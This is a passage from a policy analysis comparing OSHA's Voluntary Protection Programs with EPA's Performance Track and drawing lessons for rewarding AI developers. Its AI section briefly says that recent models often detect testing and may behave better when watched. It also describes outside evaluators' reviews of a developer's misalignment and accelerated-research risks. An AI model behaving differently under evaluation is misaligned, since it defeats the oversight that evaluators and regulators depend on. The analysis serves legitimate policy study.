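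In *OSHA Weakens Voluntary Protection Programs Integrity*, Barab (2018) argued that the changes would sacrifice quality for size because regional administrators under pressure to add members would be reluctant to remove any. He was defending a policy he had helped to run, but the earlier record supports him, since regional discretion had left 17 of GAO's 30 sites untouched. However, an automatic notice can punish a good site for an accident it could not have prevented, and it gives managers another reason to dispute that a death was work-related.

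The 2018 wording also treats contractors differently. The earlier policy made a site inactive after the death of its own employee or a contractor's, while the revised one refers to the death of "a VPP site employee" or a catastrophe. Contractors' workers often do the dangerous maintenance jobs, and many of the known cases involve them. A fire at ExxonMobil's refinery in Beaumont, Texas, injured 12 contract workers in April 2013, and two died. Another contract worker died after falling into a cooling tower's basin at a member refinery in Louisiana, according to NASP's *Worker Dies at OSHA VPP site*.

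OSHA has also lacked basic facts about contractors. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) investigated a complaint about a contract worker's death and found that OSHA had acted properly, because the worker had not been at a worksite covered by VPP. But the auditors recommended that OSHA start collecting complete information on contractors in the program, and OSHA agreed to improve.

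Information about recent years is thin, because the main counts of deaths at member sites date from 2009 to 2013. North Carolina proposed more than $46,000 in penalties after a worker died at a Greensboro plant in the summer of 2025. The inspectors' findings concerned work in confined spaces and locking machinery during maintenance. SAFTENG's *Is VPP what it used to be?* describes the plant's owner as one of the five companies with the most VPP sites, but it is unclear whether the Greensboro plant was a member.

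### Mercury at Olin

Performance Track's problems involved pollution and legal violations rather than deaths, and the public learned about them mostly from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Green Club an EPA charade* (2008). One of the article's main cases was an Olin Corporation chlorine plant on the Hiwassee River in Charleston, Tennessee.

Olin's chlorine plant used a nineteenth-century process that depends on mercury, which can damage children's developing brains. In January 2005 people living nearby learned that the plant was the state's largest mercury emitter. They asked Olin to switch to a mercury-free process, as about 100 other chlorine producers had done, but Olin refused. That fall EPA invited the plant to join Performance Track, and it became a member in 2006. In 2007 Tennessee warned people not to eat some of the river's fish.

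Olin had not broken its mercury limit, which EPA had set specially for the few plants that still used the old process. The company said switching would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and threaten nearly 1,000 jobs. It also said new equipment had cut its mercury emissions by 63% since December 2006. Olin had paid for that equipment before it joined, so the cut is hard to credit to the program.

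EPA said the plant met its criteria. Fiorino, who managed the program, told the paper that Olin's mercury emissions were irrelevant to its membership. He said that whether meeting the criteria made Olin a green company was "a larger issue". He was right about the rules, which did not exclude heavy polluters that obeyed the law.

### DuPont's laboratory

The case against EPA is stronger at DuPont's Stine Haskell Research Center in Newark, Delaware. In 2004 and 2005 EPA praised the laboratory through Performance Track for, among other things, recycling the mercury from its light bulbs. In July 2004 EPA's enforcement staff formally accused DuPont of withholding information about the health risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. PFOA had got into the drinking water of nearly 50,000 people near a DuPont plant in West Virginia.

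DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The laboratory stayed in Performance Track for more than a year afterwards, until EPA asked it in 2007 not to reapply. DuPont said it had chosen to withdraw its renewal application and that EPA's reply had called the laboratory an environmental leader.

The Inquirer reported that members had committed more than 100 violations and paid $15.25 million in fines since 2003. The DuPont penalty made up two-thirds of that money. The violation count is also hard to interpret without a matching figure for non-members. A confidential 2006 analysis by EPA's own enforcement officials is better evidence. They found six members with serious violations and 43 others facing formal enforcement action, together roughly one in eight of the program's 370 members at the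 end of 2005.

Performance Track's staff objected that the analysis relied on a database full of errors. The enforcement officials conceded the errors but pointed out that they worked in both directions. The database wrongly listed at least 28 facilities as members, which in theory entitled them to fewer inspections. One was the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. (Fiorino called this a misunderstanding.)

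### Rising releases

The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, had earlier checked members' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. It found that toxic releases at seven large factories had risen after they joined, by a total of two million pounds between 2000 and 2004. EPA replied that the study contained errors, but it later decided to review such data itself.

The Inquirer found that some of the same companies were still increasing their releases. At Verso Paper's mill in Jay, Maine, releases had risen 160% since 2001, to 1.9 million pounds a year. In all, the paper found at least a dozen members with rising releases.

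These figures measure the weight of the chemicals, without adjusting for toxicity or for how much the factories produced. The press cases show that a factory could more than double its toxic releases without breaking any condition of membership, provided it had made its promises about something else. They do not show that members in general were polluting more, because they leave out the plants that improved. In the EPA inspector general's random sample, far more members had cut their releases since joining than had increased them.

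EPA removed members, probably more readily than OSHA did. It asked 82 to withdraw, about a tenth of all it ever admitted. Fifteen of the 82 had repeatedly violated pollution rules. EPA also asked a U.S. Steel facility near Pittsburgh to leave, having admitted it despite a questionable record. Performance Track's three-year terms made removal easier, because EPA could ask a member not to reapply, as it did with DuPont. OSHA's Star membership has no end date, so OSHA must act to end it.

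### One site at a time

Both agencies judged each site separately, so a company could advertise a certified plant while another of its plants was in trouble. Pfizer had nine facilities in Performance Track when it paid a $975,000 fine in June 2008 for leaks of hazardous chemicals at a former factory in Connecticut. EPA's head, Stephen Johnson, defended the practice by comparing a company to a family with two sons, arguing that if one "messes up", that is no reason to withhold praise from the other for doing an outstanding job.

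The comparison works when plants run their own affairs, but head offices often set maintenance budgets and safety rules for all their plants. International Paper and Georgia-Pacific each had four VPP sites where workers had died since 2000. Both companies had many sites in the program, so the deaths may reflect their size, but OSHA reviewed each site alone, which made it hard to find out.

Barab told the Center for Public Integrity that the influence of head offices varies from company to company, so it is hard to set a general rule. But he saw a "systemic safety problem" at BP, where OSHA had found many of the same problems from plant to plant. BP had seven VPP sites at the time, most of them in the Alaskan oil fields, where the state, not federal OSHA, was responsible for supervising them.

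## Why did EPA end Performance Track while VPP survived?

Lisa Jackson halted Performance Track within two months of becoming head of EPA. She had already dismissed it as a program of little value, and no law required EPA to keep it. The officials who took over OSHA that year thought VPP was badly run but worth having. They tried to shift staff and money from it to inspections, and dropped part of that plan a year later. Neither agency could show that membership made sites safer or cleaner, so results can't explain why only VPP survived.

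### Jackson's decision

Before she became head of EPA, Jackson ran New Jersey's environmental department. EPA had long pressed the department to become a partner in Performance Track, but the state refused. *The People's Agents*, a blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors strong regulation, quotes her as calling Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value" and dates the remark to October 2008. The Philadelphia Inquirer published its investigation of the program that December, so the article can't have formed her opinion, though it may have made closing the program easier.

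Jackson was more polite in her EPA memo of March 16, 2009, *Next Steps for the National Environmental Performance Track Program*. She wrote that the program came from "a different era" and might not address current challenges, and that members of Congress and others had asked EPA to pause. She did not mention the Inquirer, the inspector general's findings or the relief from inspections.

Two other passages in the memo come closer to criticism. Jackson wrote that voluntary efforts should add to regulation, not replace it, whereas EPA had once promoted Performance Track as a way to change the regulatory system. She also wrote that leading companies had cut their energy use and greenhouse gas emissions in nearly all cases because doing so was profitable. Jackson did not draw the conclusion herself, but if she was right, many of these companies would have made the same cuts without EPA's recognition,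 which is known as the additionality problem.

Jackson's memo said she was halting the program "with the intent of refining those concepts", which left some hope for it. Nine days later Charles Kent, the official in charge of closing it, told members that they could keep displaying their certificates as a record of past achievement but should stop calling themselves members (EPA 2009). They immediately lost their low priority for routine inspections and had to give up the other regulatory benefits. EPA also canceled its agreements with states, but it expected the states' own programs to continue and urged members to join them.

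EPA officially ended the program on May 14 with its *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009). The notice refers to the two memos and gives no further reasons.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an outside group, offered a more political explanation. It said Performance Track deserved to end and cited the program as an example of Republican and industry efforts to replace enforcement with rewards, though it acknowledged that the Clinton administration had launched it. This explanation fits Jackson's earlier remark, but her memo doesn't confirm it.

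Supporters could fairly object that Jackson halted the program before promising two reviews, one by a public advisory committee and one, already underway, by RAND. When RAND recommended in 2010 that EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programs, Performance Track had been closed for a year. Companies that had applied in fall 2008 never got a decision, because EPA postponed their applications when the administration changed and then stopped admitting anyone. But waiting for RAND would not have told Jackson whether the program reduced pollution, since RAND had not designed its study to measure that.

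Jackson's memo halted only Performance Track, one of the dozens of voluntary programs EPA had created, and she wrote that encouraging good stewardship was still EPA's policy. EPA kept Energy Star, for example, which labels energy-efficient products. Energy Star tests products against a standard and doesn't excuse their makers from inspections, so EPA takes much less risk when it praises a member than it did with Performance Track.

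### The evaluation OSHA promised

VPP came under attack in the same months. It had grown from 678 sites to 2,161 under President Bush, according to ISHN, and GAO was about to report that OSHA could not ensure that all participating sites were qualified. Jordan Barab, then acting head of OSHA, told a House subcommittee that he would free staff for enforcement. Safety News Alert's *OSHA de-emphasizes assistance program to free up funds for enforcement* reports that he also wanted time to deal with GAO's concerns. OSHA stopped giving its regional offices goals for signing up new sites.

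In June 2009 the Department of Labor announced that OSHA would conduct a "comprehensive evaluation" of VPP and of its Alliance Program, under which it works with trade associations and other groups. The evaluation was meant to determine how effective the programs were and how to divide resources between cooperation and enforcement. Barab conceded that OSHA had not adequately addressed GAO's 2004 advice to evaluate its voluntary programs before expanding them.

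Almost two years later, David Michaels, by then head of OSHA, appointed a team to review VPP. Its six members all worked for OSHA, five as managers in regional or area offices and one as an analyst in the directorate that oversees the program. They surveyed OSHA staff, read the agency's policies and met outside groups. *Voluntary Protection Programs Review* (Smith, Griffin and colleagues, 2011) made 34 recommendations on topics such as databases, reviewer training and what to do after a death.

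Some of these recommendations later became policy. In 2013, OSHA adopted the team's proposal to make a site "inactive" while the agency investigates a death. The team also suggested exploring whether sites could "graduate" from VPP, as they can now through Emeritus. OSHA kept the Merit level, which the team had advised abolishing. The team wanted members to keep their exemption from routine inspections even in industries that OSHA had targeted in a national inspection campaign.

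GAO had faulted OSHA's national office for not checking whether regions followed the rules, but the team wanted the office to review fewer of the regions' reapprovals. It found that the office was reviewing every one, slowly, and some regions complained that the office cared more about grammar than technical content. The team recommended spot checks instead, though it also wanted national staff to take part in audits of the regions.

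The team did not measure whether VPP reduced injuries. It reported that OSHA's staff were "committed to the belief that VPP is effective". Its last recommendation, 29 years after VPP began, was to create another team to find ways of tracking the program's performance. Michaels received the report in November 2011, and the public first saw it the following August, according to Monforton (2012), who had asked OSHA's press office about it and got no reply.

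### The money OSHA tried to move

The more immediate threat to VPP was the budget. In February 2010 the Obama administration asked Congress for $573 million for OSHA in fiscal 2011, an increase of $14 million. EHS Today's *DOL 2011 Budget Request Includes OSHA Increase, Focus on Enforcement* quotes Michaels saying OSHA would hire 25 inspectors and move 35 employees to enforcement from compliance assistance, the budget category that includes VPP. At the 2015 rate of 36 inspections a year each, those 35 employees could make about 1,260 inspections a year.

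Labor Secretary Hilda Solis also said the administration was looking for money for VPP outside the government. *It's official* (Hosier, 2010) reported that VPP's own budget would fall by 4.1%. That figure probably describes federal compliance assistance as a whole, because OSHA paid for VPP out of that larger account.

Officials praised the program even as they tried to shrink it. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, quoted Michaels as saying that VPP companies "do an excellent job". In ISHN's *OSHA ponders how to fund VPP* (2010), Barab explained that spending less on VPP would free inspectors' time, but said the program "makes a valuable contribution to workplace safety". The Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association (VPPPA) told its members not to worry. Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Unruffled by OSHA's VPP Shift* (2010) noted that the association's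 director, R. Davis Layne, was an OSHA veteran.

OSHA's budget for VPP, free consultations for small employers and other help for businesses was $128.2 million in fiscal 2010, according to *Testimony of Rebecca L. Reindel* (Reindel, 2025). The administration asked for $126.1 million for fiscal 2011, but Congress again provided $128.2 million. These totals don't show how much OSHA spent on VPP, so the program may still have lost staff to other work.

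The administration then dropped its plan for outside funding. In the Department of Labor's *2012 DOL Budget* (2011), an online question-and-answer session held that February, a reporter asked why money had gone back into compliance assistance. Michaels answered that OSHA was "no longer proposing alternative funding" for VPP and would pay for it from its ordinary budget, but he gave no reason. Republicans had taken control of the House a month earlier, which may have made the plan look hopeless, but no document confirms that.

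OSHA tried again in its fiscal 2013 request, proposing to cut compliance assistance by about $3 million. The request would have left 264 staff for this work, down from 324 in fiscal 2008. According to ISHN, spending on compliance assistance usually rises under Republican presidents and falls under Democrats. In 2011, VPP still had the equivalent of about 48 full-time staff in OSHA's regions, ranging from half a position in one region to more than 15 in another.

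### Why the outcomes differed

The table lists the most likely causes. Most of the facts in it are well documented, but their role in the outcome usually is not.

| Possible cause | Performance Track | VPP | Did it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the new agency leaders | Jackson saw little value in it | Michaels and Barab praised it while seeking to spend less on it | Documented in their own words |
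| Age in 2009 | 9 years | 27 years | Conjecture |
| Members' association | Young | Founded in the mid-1980s, with a former OSHA official as director | Plausible, but no record of what it achieved in 2010 |
| Unions | No formal role | Unions must consent at unionized sites | Conjecture |
| Visit before admission | None | About four days | Conjecture |
| Entry test based on results | None | Injury rates below an industry average | Supporters rely on the figures, but their effect in 2009 is conjecture |
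| Organized critics | Environmental groups, the press | National unions, the press | Both programs had them |
| Link to the Bush administration | Spent nearly all its life under Bush | Tripled in size under Bush | Applies to both |

Criticism and the link to President Bush explain little on their own, because VPP had both. ISHN noted in 2010 that national unions had long criticized OSHA's emphasis on VPP, and the Center for Public Integrity reported on deaths at member sites in 2011. But Performance Track's bad press came just before a new administration arrived, while VPP's worst press came after Michaels had spent more than a year in office and committed to keeping the program.

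Because VPP tests applicants' injury rates, its defenders could cite a simple figure, while EPA had none as simple for Performance Track. VPP members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. In its evaluation for 2021, OSHA converts that gap into about 4,035 injuries "avoided" at ordinary fixed sites. The 50% figure appears in nearly every argument for the program, although the entry test alone could produce such a gap.

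Local unions probably helped VPP survive too. Williams (2025), speaking for the members' association in *Testimony to the United States House of Representatives Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, said that nearly 500 union locals had signed VPP agreements, including more than 170 from the electrical workers' union. VPP gives a local influence over its employer, because the local can end the site's membership by withdrawing support. National union leaders have opposed the inspection exemption since 1982. The national federation has to think about workers at other sites, who may lose an inspector to VPP work.

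The clearest cause is that Jackson wanted to end Performance Track, while OSHA's leaders did not want to end VPP. Both programs rested on agency policy, so one official could end either with a memo. It is harder to establish why the leaders differed. Jackson had seen Performance Track from a state agency that refused to join it, whereas Michaels and Barab took over a program that OSHA's own staff believed in. With only two programs to compare, nobody can separate the influence of age, unions, visits and lobbying on those judgments.

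VPP outlived Performance Track without better evidence that it changed its members. In July 2025, when VPP was 43 years old, AFL-CIO safety director Reindel told Congress that nobody had ever evaluated it comprehensively and independently.

### The Michael Enzi bill

Since 2025, VPP's supporters in Congress have tried to protect it from a memo like Jackson's. On April 10, 2025, Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, and Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to make VPP permanent, and Senator Tim Sheehy introduced a companion bill the same day. They named it after Michael Enzi, a late Wyoming senator who had championed the program. A release from Harshbarger's office, *Congresswoman Harshbarger's Bill to Permanently Authorize OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program Advances* (2025), gives the bill's purpose as preventing VPP from being "eliminated or defunded at the whim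 of any administration". The release also gives the number of VPP worksites as 2,200, about the same as in 2015, but Williams had told Congress two months earlier that there were nearly 1,900.

Bill Sponsor's *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the text that a House committee approved. Its main terms are these:

- OSHA must run VPP, building on the existing program, and current members in good standing may stay in.
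- Members are exempt from routine inspections by law. At present OSHA grants that exemption as a matter of policy and could withdraw it.
- OSHA may not charge employers to join or to take part.
- At least 5% of OSHA's funds must go to carrying out the act, which also covers a tiered program for evaluating safety systems.
- OSHA must issue final regulations within two years.

The bill would loosen the current arrangements in two ways. OSHA can now turn to enforcement if a site refuses to fix a hazard. Under the bill, sites would have to correct serious hazards within 90 days or as soon as practicable, but on-site visits "shall not result in enforcement of citations," with no exception for a refusal. Special government employees, who are volunteers from member companies, would also conduct the audits under the direct supervision of OSHA staff. Read literally, this would give the volunteers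 the main role in visits that OSHA employees now lead.

The bill also includes GAO's three recommendations from 2009, almost word for word. OSHA would have to document what its regions do after a death, make sure they follow its rules, and set goals and measures for the program. It would not have to compare members with similar sites outside VPP or commission an independent study, so it could comply without learning whether membership prevents injuries.

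### Five percent of a shrinking agency

Reindel puts OSHA's budget at about $632 million, so the 5% floor would come to $31.6 million. The association estimates that VPP now gets less than 1%, or under $6.3 million. The bill provides no new money, so at least $25 million would have to come from OSHA's other work. An inspection costs $3,400 on average, so if OSHA took all of the money from enforcement, it would make about 7,400 fewer inspections a year, about a fifth of the 34,682 it made in fiscal 2024. OSHA could instead take the money from its other help for employers, including free consultations for small businesses.

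OSHA has few resources to spare. The number of federal inspectors was already falling when the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by about $50 million, or 8%, and eliminating 223 staff positions. Reindel's figures show planned inspections falling from 34,374 to 24,929. At that pace, she calculated, federal OSHA would take 266 years to inspect every workplace under its jurisdiction once, compared with 84 years in the early 1990s.

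At a July 2025 House hearing reported by ISHN, the Republican chair, Ryan Mackenzie, praised VPP as a proactive approach that doesn't "rely solely on inspections". Ilhan Omar, the senior Democrat, replied that such programs are "no substitute for clear standards that are actively enforced". Reindel opposed any expansion of VPP, arguing that employers who do the best work don't need an exemption from inspections and that most members are large companies that would have safety programs anyway. Williams answered the second point indirectly, saying that practices developed at member sites spread to other workplaces, but he offered no measurements.

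Although the bill had bipartisan sponsors, only Republicans voted for it in committee, which approved it on September 17, 2025, by 19 to 16, according to Bill Sponsor. The latest recorded action came on March 3, 2026, when the committee formally reported the bill, making it eligible for a vote by the full House. The Senate version went to committee when Sheehy introduced it.

VPP is in good standing with the current administration. OSHA rewrote the program's manual this year, and Occupational Health & Safety reported that the members' association endorsed the changes. But VPP has over a fifth fewer sites than the 2,447 that the OSHA team counted in July 2011. Williams told Congress that VPP "can be eliminated at any time, for any reason, by any party". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and a future head of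 OSHA could still close VPP as Jackson closed Performance Track.

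## What does the record imply for rewarding AI developers?

The record of VPP and Performance Track supports rewarding AI developers for letting outsiders check their work. It gives much less support to rewarding them for being safe, because nobody has a measure of AI safety as good as an injury rate, and even injury rates did not let OSHA pick out the best sites. Governments already have several voluntary arrangements with AI companies, most of which require only a signature.

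### Arrangements in place or proposed

The European Union has the arrangement most like inspection relief. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, promises in its *General FAQ* that for companies that follow the code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". The FAQ also mentions "increased trust", and the Commission's invitation to sign offered predictability and less paperwork. According to Chambers' *Introduction*, a legal guide to the code, signatories, unlike other companies, also got a year's grace from fines if they did not fully carry out their commitments. That year is over if it began in August 2025, when the duties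 took effect.

A company signs the code by sending in a form, and the Commission rewards it for that promise, whereas OSHA admits a site only after a visit. But a company that never signs still has to obey the Act, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for that chapter.

The American arrangements have no such law behind them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The government created no way to monitor what the companies then did, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

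OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that let a government testing center, the US AI Safety Institute, examine their models directly. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later it still had not released the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's staff, who work for the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

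The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in December. By December 31 each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

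SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offers the largest reward. Developers that a private body certifies would get an affirmative defense in civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI, as the Reason Foundation explains in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. An affirmative defense can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true.

| Arrangement | Entry test | Reward | Checking | Exit |
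|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A signed form | Enforcement centers on the code; less paperwork; more trust | The Commission monitors adherence | Opting out of a chapter forfeits its benefits; the law still applies |
| White House commitments, 2023 | A public promise | Publicity | None | No penalty |
| Testing agreements with the US center | A signed agreement | Government risk assessment of the company's models | Government staff test the models | Voluntary |
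| White House accord, 2026 | A signature | Publicity, and a signal of no regulation for now | An auditor that the company hires; a board committee | No penalty |
| California's SB 813 (proposed) | Certification by an independent private body | A defense in civil lawsuits | Certifiers report publicly every year | The defense depends on the certificate |

Except for the California bill, these arrangements resemble EPA's 33/50 program, with its one-page promises, more than VPP.

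### What companies did about the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the White House commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws, and whether it limits access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half, so the wording of the commitments left a lot to judgment.

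The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Their scores for individual companies imply 17% (8 of 48 possible points).

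The scores are based on published evidence, though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company with excellent security that it keeps secret would score zero for security. The scores can also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did other things that undercut it.

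We cannot tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything, since it has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Self-selection is visible even among the signatories. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly got companies to promise what they were already doing. Managers of Performance Track members had similarly called joining an "easy decision".

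AI developers can also easily break their best-known promises quietly. According to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got 1% to 2%. An agency that had given OpenAI a prize for the pledge would have praised the company for something it did not do.

### A proposal modeled on VPP

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, applies VPP to AI most directly. Arbel argues that government should use rewards because American politics currently leaves little room for mandates, and that rewards can also help researchers discover what good safety rules would be. The proposals include tax credits for safety research and a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" for perhaps three organizations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods. A public leaderboard would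 record who solves known safety problems first. An "AI Safety Charter" would give leading companies priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and lighter compliance procedures.

Arbel concludes that such programs "work because visible honors shift what good engineers optimize for", citing as evidence that VPP members' injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. The figure does not support that conclusion, because VPP's entry test can create a gap of that size by itself.

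Arbel's other example is the Baldrige Award, a government prize for quality management. An analysis commissioned by the agency that runs it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated benefits of about 820 times the costs. As with VPP, an evaluator would want to know how much the winners would have improved without the prize.

Arbel also argues that companies cannot easily fake prestige, because nobody can consistently cheat their way to the top of a public leaderboard. VPP gives reason to doubt this, since a plant can pass the program's injury-rate test by leaving a few cases off its log. Arbel does acknowledge that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so progress in capability can look like progress in safety. A leaderboard built on such tests would reward the most capable model.

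The proposal is stronger where it doesn't depend on VPP's results. A medal for publishing a useful safety method would reward something other companies can see and copy, and the public would benefit even if the winner had planned to do the work anyway. An award for a company's general safety would need evidence that nobody has yet.

Other authors draw more broadly on older regulation. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) uses OSHA, banking and cybersecurity as case studies for AI standards. RAND, which had assessed Performance Track, outlines several possible regimes in a report on AI security. In one, the government authorizes developers to supply federal agencies, and in another, an industry consortium certifies firms. RAND lists verification and enforcement among the elements that any such regime needs. The White House accord has weak verification and no enforcement.

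### How far the comparison holds

Low membership held back both older programs but would matter less in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and an agency could assess all of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* At that pace, assessing all six signatories of the accord would take 66 weeks of work, so two teams could do it every year. But an agency would have many questions to answer about each company, and METR examined only one.

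The small number of AI developers would also make a program hard to evaluate, because if all six companies joined, there would be no similar non-members to compare them with. And one developer that stayed out could cause as much harm as any member, so an agency could not make up for a refusal by recruiting others, as EPA could when a paper mill declined to join.

The main reward that OSHA and EPA offered, relief from routine inspections, is unavailable in much of the world. The US government has no routine safety inspections of AI developers to waive. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press story in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The US also lacks the threat of stricter inspection that motivates firms in Harrington's model. The EU has a law to enforce, so the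 Commission can offer relief of some value.

Without inspections to waive, a government has to offer other rewards, such as advantages in government purchasing or relief from lawsuits. Relief from lawsuits is a large reward but a risky one, because someone harmed by a certified model may lose the right to damages if a certifier approved the developer. Under the participation paradox that Coglianese and Nash describe, officials who fear that outcome would make the certificate harder to earn, and fewer companies would apply.

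AI also lacks anything like an injury rate. The harms people fear most, such as an attack using a weapon that a model helped to design, are rare or have never happened. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful developer would have a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years and the careless one a 90% chance, so a clean decade would barely help an agency tell them apart. Barab made the same point about chemical plants with low injury rates.

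Lesser incidents are more common. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their work with outside evaluators after several cases in which AI systems acted improperly or unexpectedly, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An agency could count such incidents, but as with OSHA's rate test, a company that searches thoroughly and reports everything would seem worse than one that ignores problems.

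Safety tests, the obvious substitute for an injury rate, can mislead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, said the results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents working together. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. Arranging tests before release is also hard, and Tech Policy Press quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling it "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

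OSHA can reasonably wait three to five years between visits to a refinery, because the equipment there may stay the same for years. But an AI developer may replace its best model within months, and a certificate based on the old model would then describe a product that few people use.

### An outsider corrects a company's own report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it reaches that point. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

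Anthropic showed METR the private version, which was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, with a note that the true figure might well exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. The public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have been much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Later in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own line, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

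An outsider with only the public report could not have made this correction. GAO likewise found errors in VPP members' reported injury rates by comparing them with the figures OSHA's reviewers had noted.

The case also shows how much an outsider can depend on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR fully controlled its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. But readers have to trust its judgment, a situation METR called less than ideal. The public file on a VPP site has a similar gap because it omits corrected hazards.

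Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the published test scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 after allowing for an unusually large training run. Readers cannot settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence. The correction to the August report doesn't depend on who is right, though, because METR based it on Anthropic's own private figures.

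Other reviews had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions, and METR expected later reviews to have different terms. Under the White House accord, each company will hire its own auditor. NPR describes outside evaluators as having much less power than the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest with them.

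### Why willing disclosure is worth rewarding

Regulators know far less about advanced AI than OSHA knows about paper machines. Most public information about the risks comes from the developers, and much of the rest comes from outsiders to whom the developers gave access. The strongest argument for a recognition program in AI is that it could make more of this information public.

Anthropic's risk report is a good example of voluntary disclosure. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of such documents but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff, according to METR's assessment as cited in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,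 accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have helped other companies go faster and made the risks worse.

This openness led to a public correction when METR's review contradicted the impression that Anthropic's report had given. A developer that had published no report and given no evaluator access would have avoided this. If companies expect only embarrassment from being candid, fewer will be candid, and a modest public reward could partly offset that embarrassment.

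EPA's Audit Policy is a better model for such a reward than VPP because it reduces fines for self-reported violations without promising fewer inspections. An AI regulator could reduce penalties for a developer that promptly reports a dangerous incident and still check that developer as often as any other. This approach works only where penalties exist, so it suits the EU better than the United States today.

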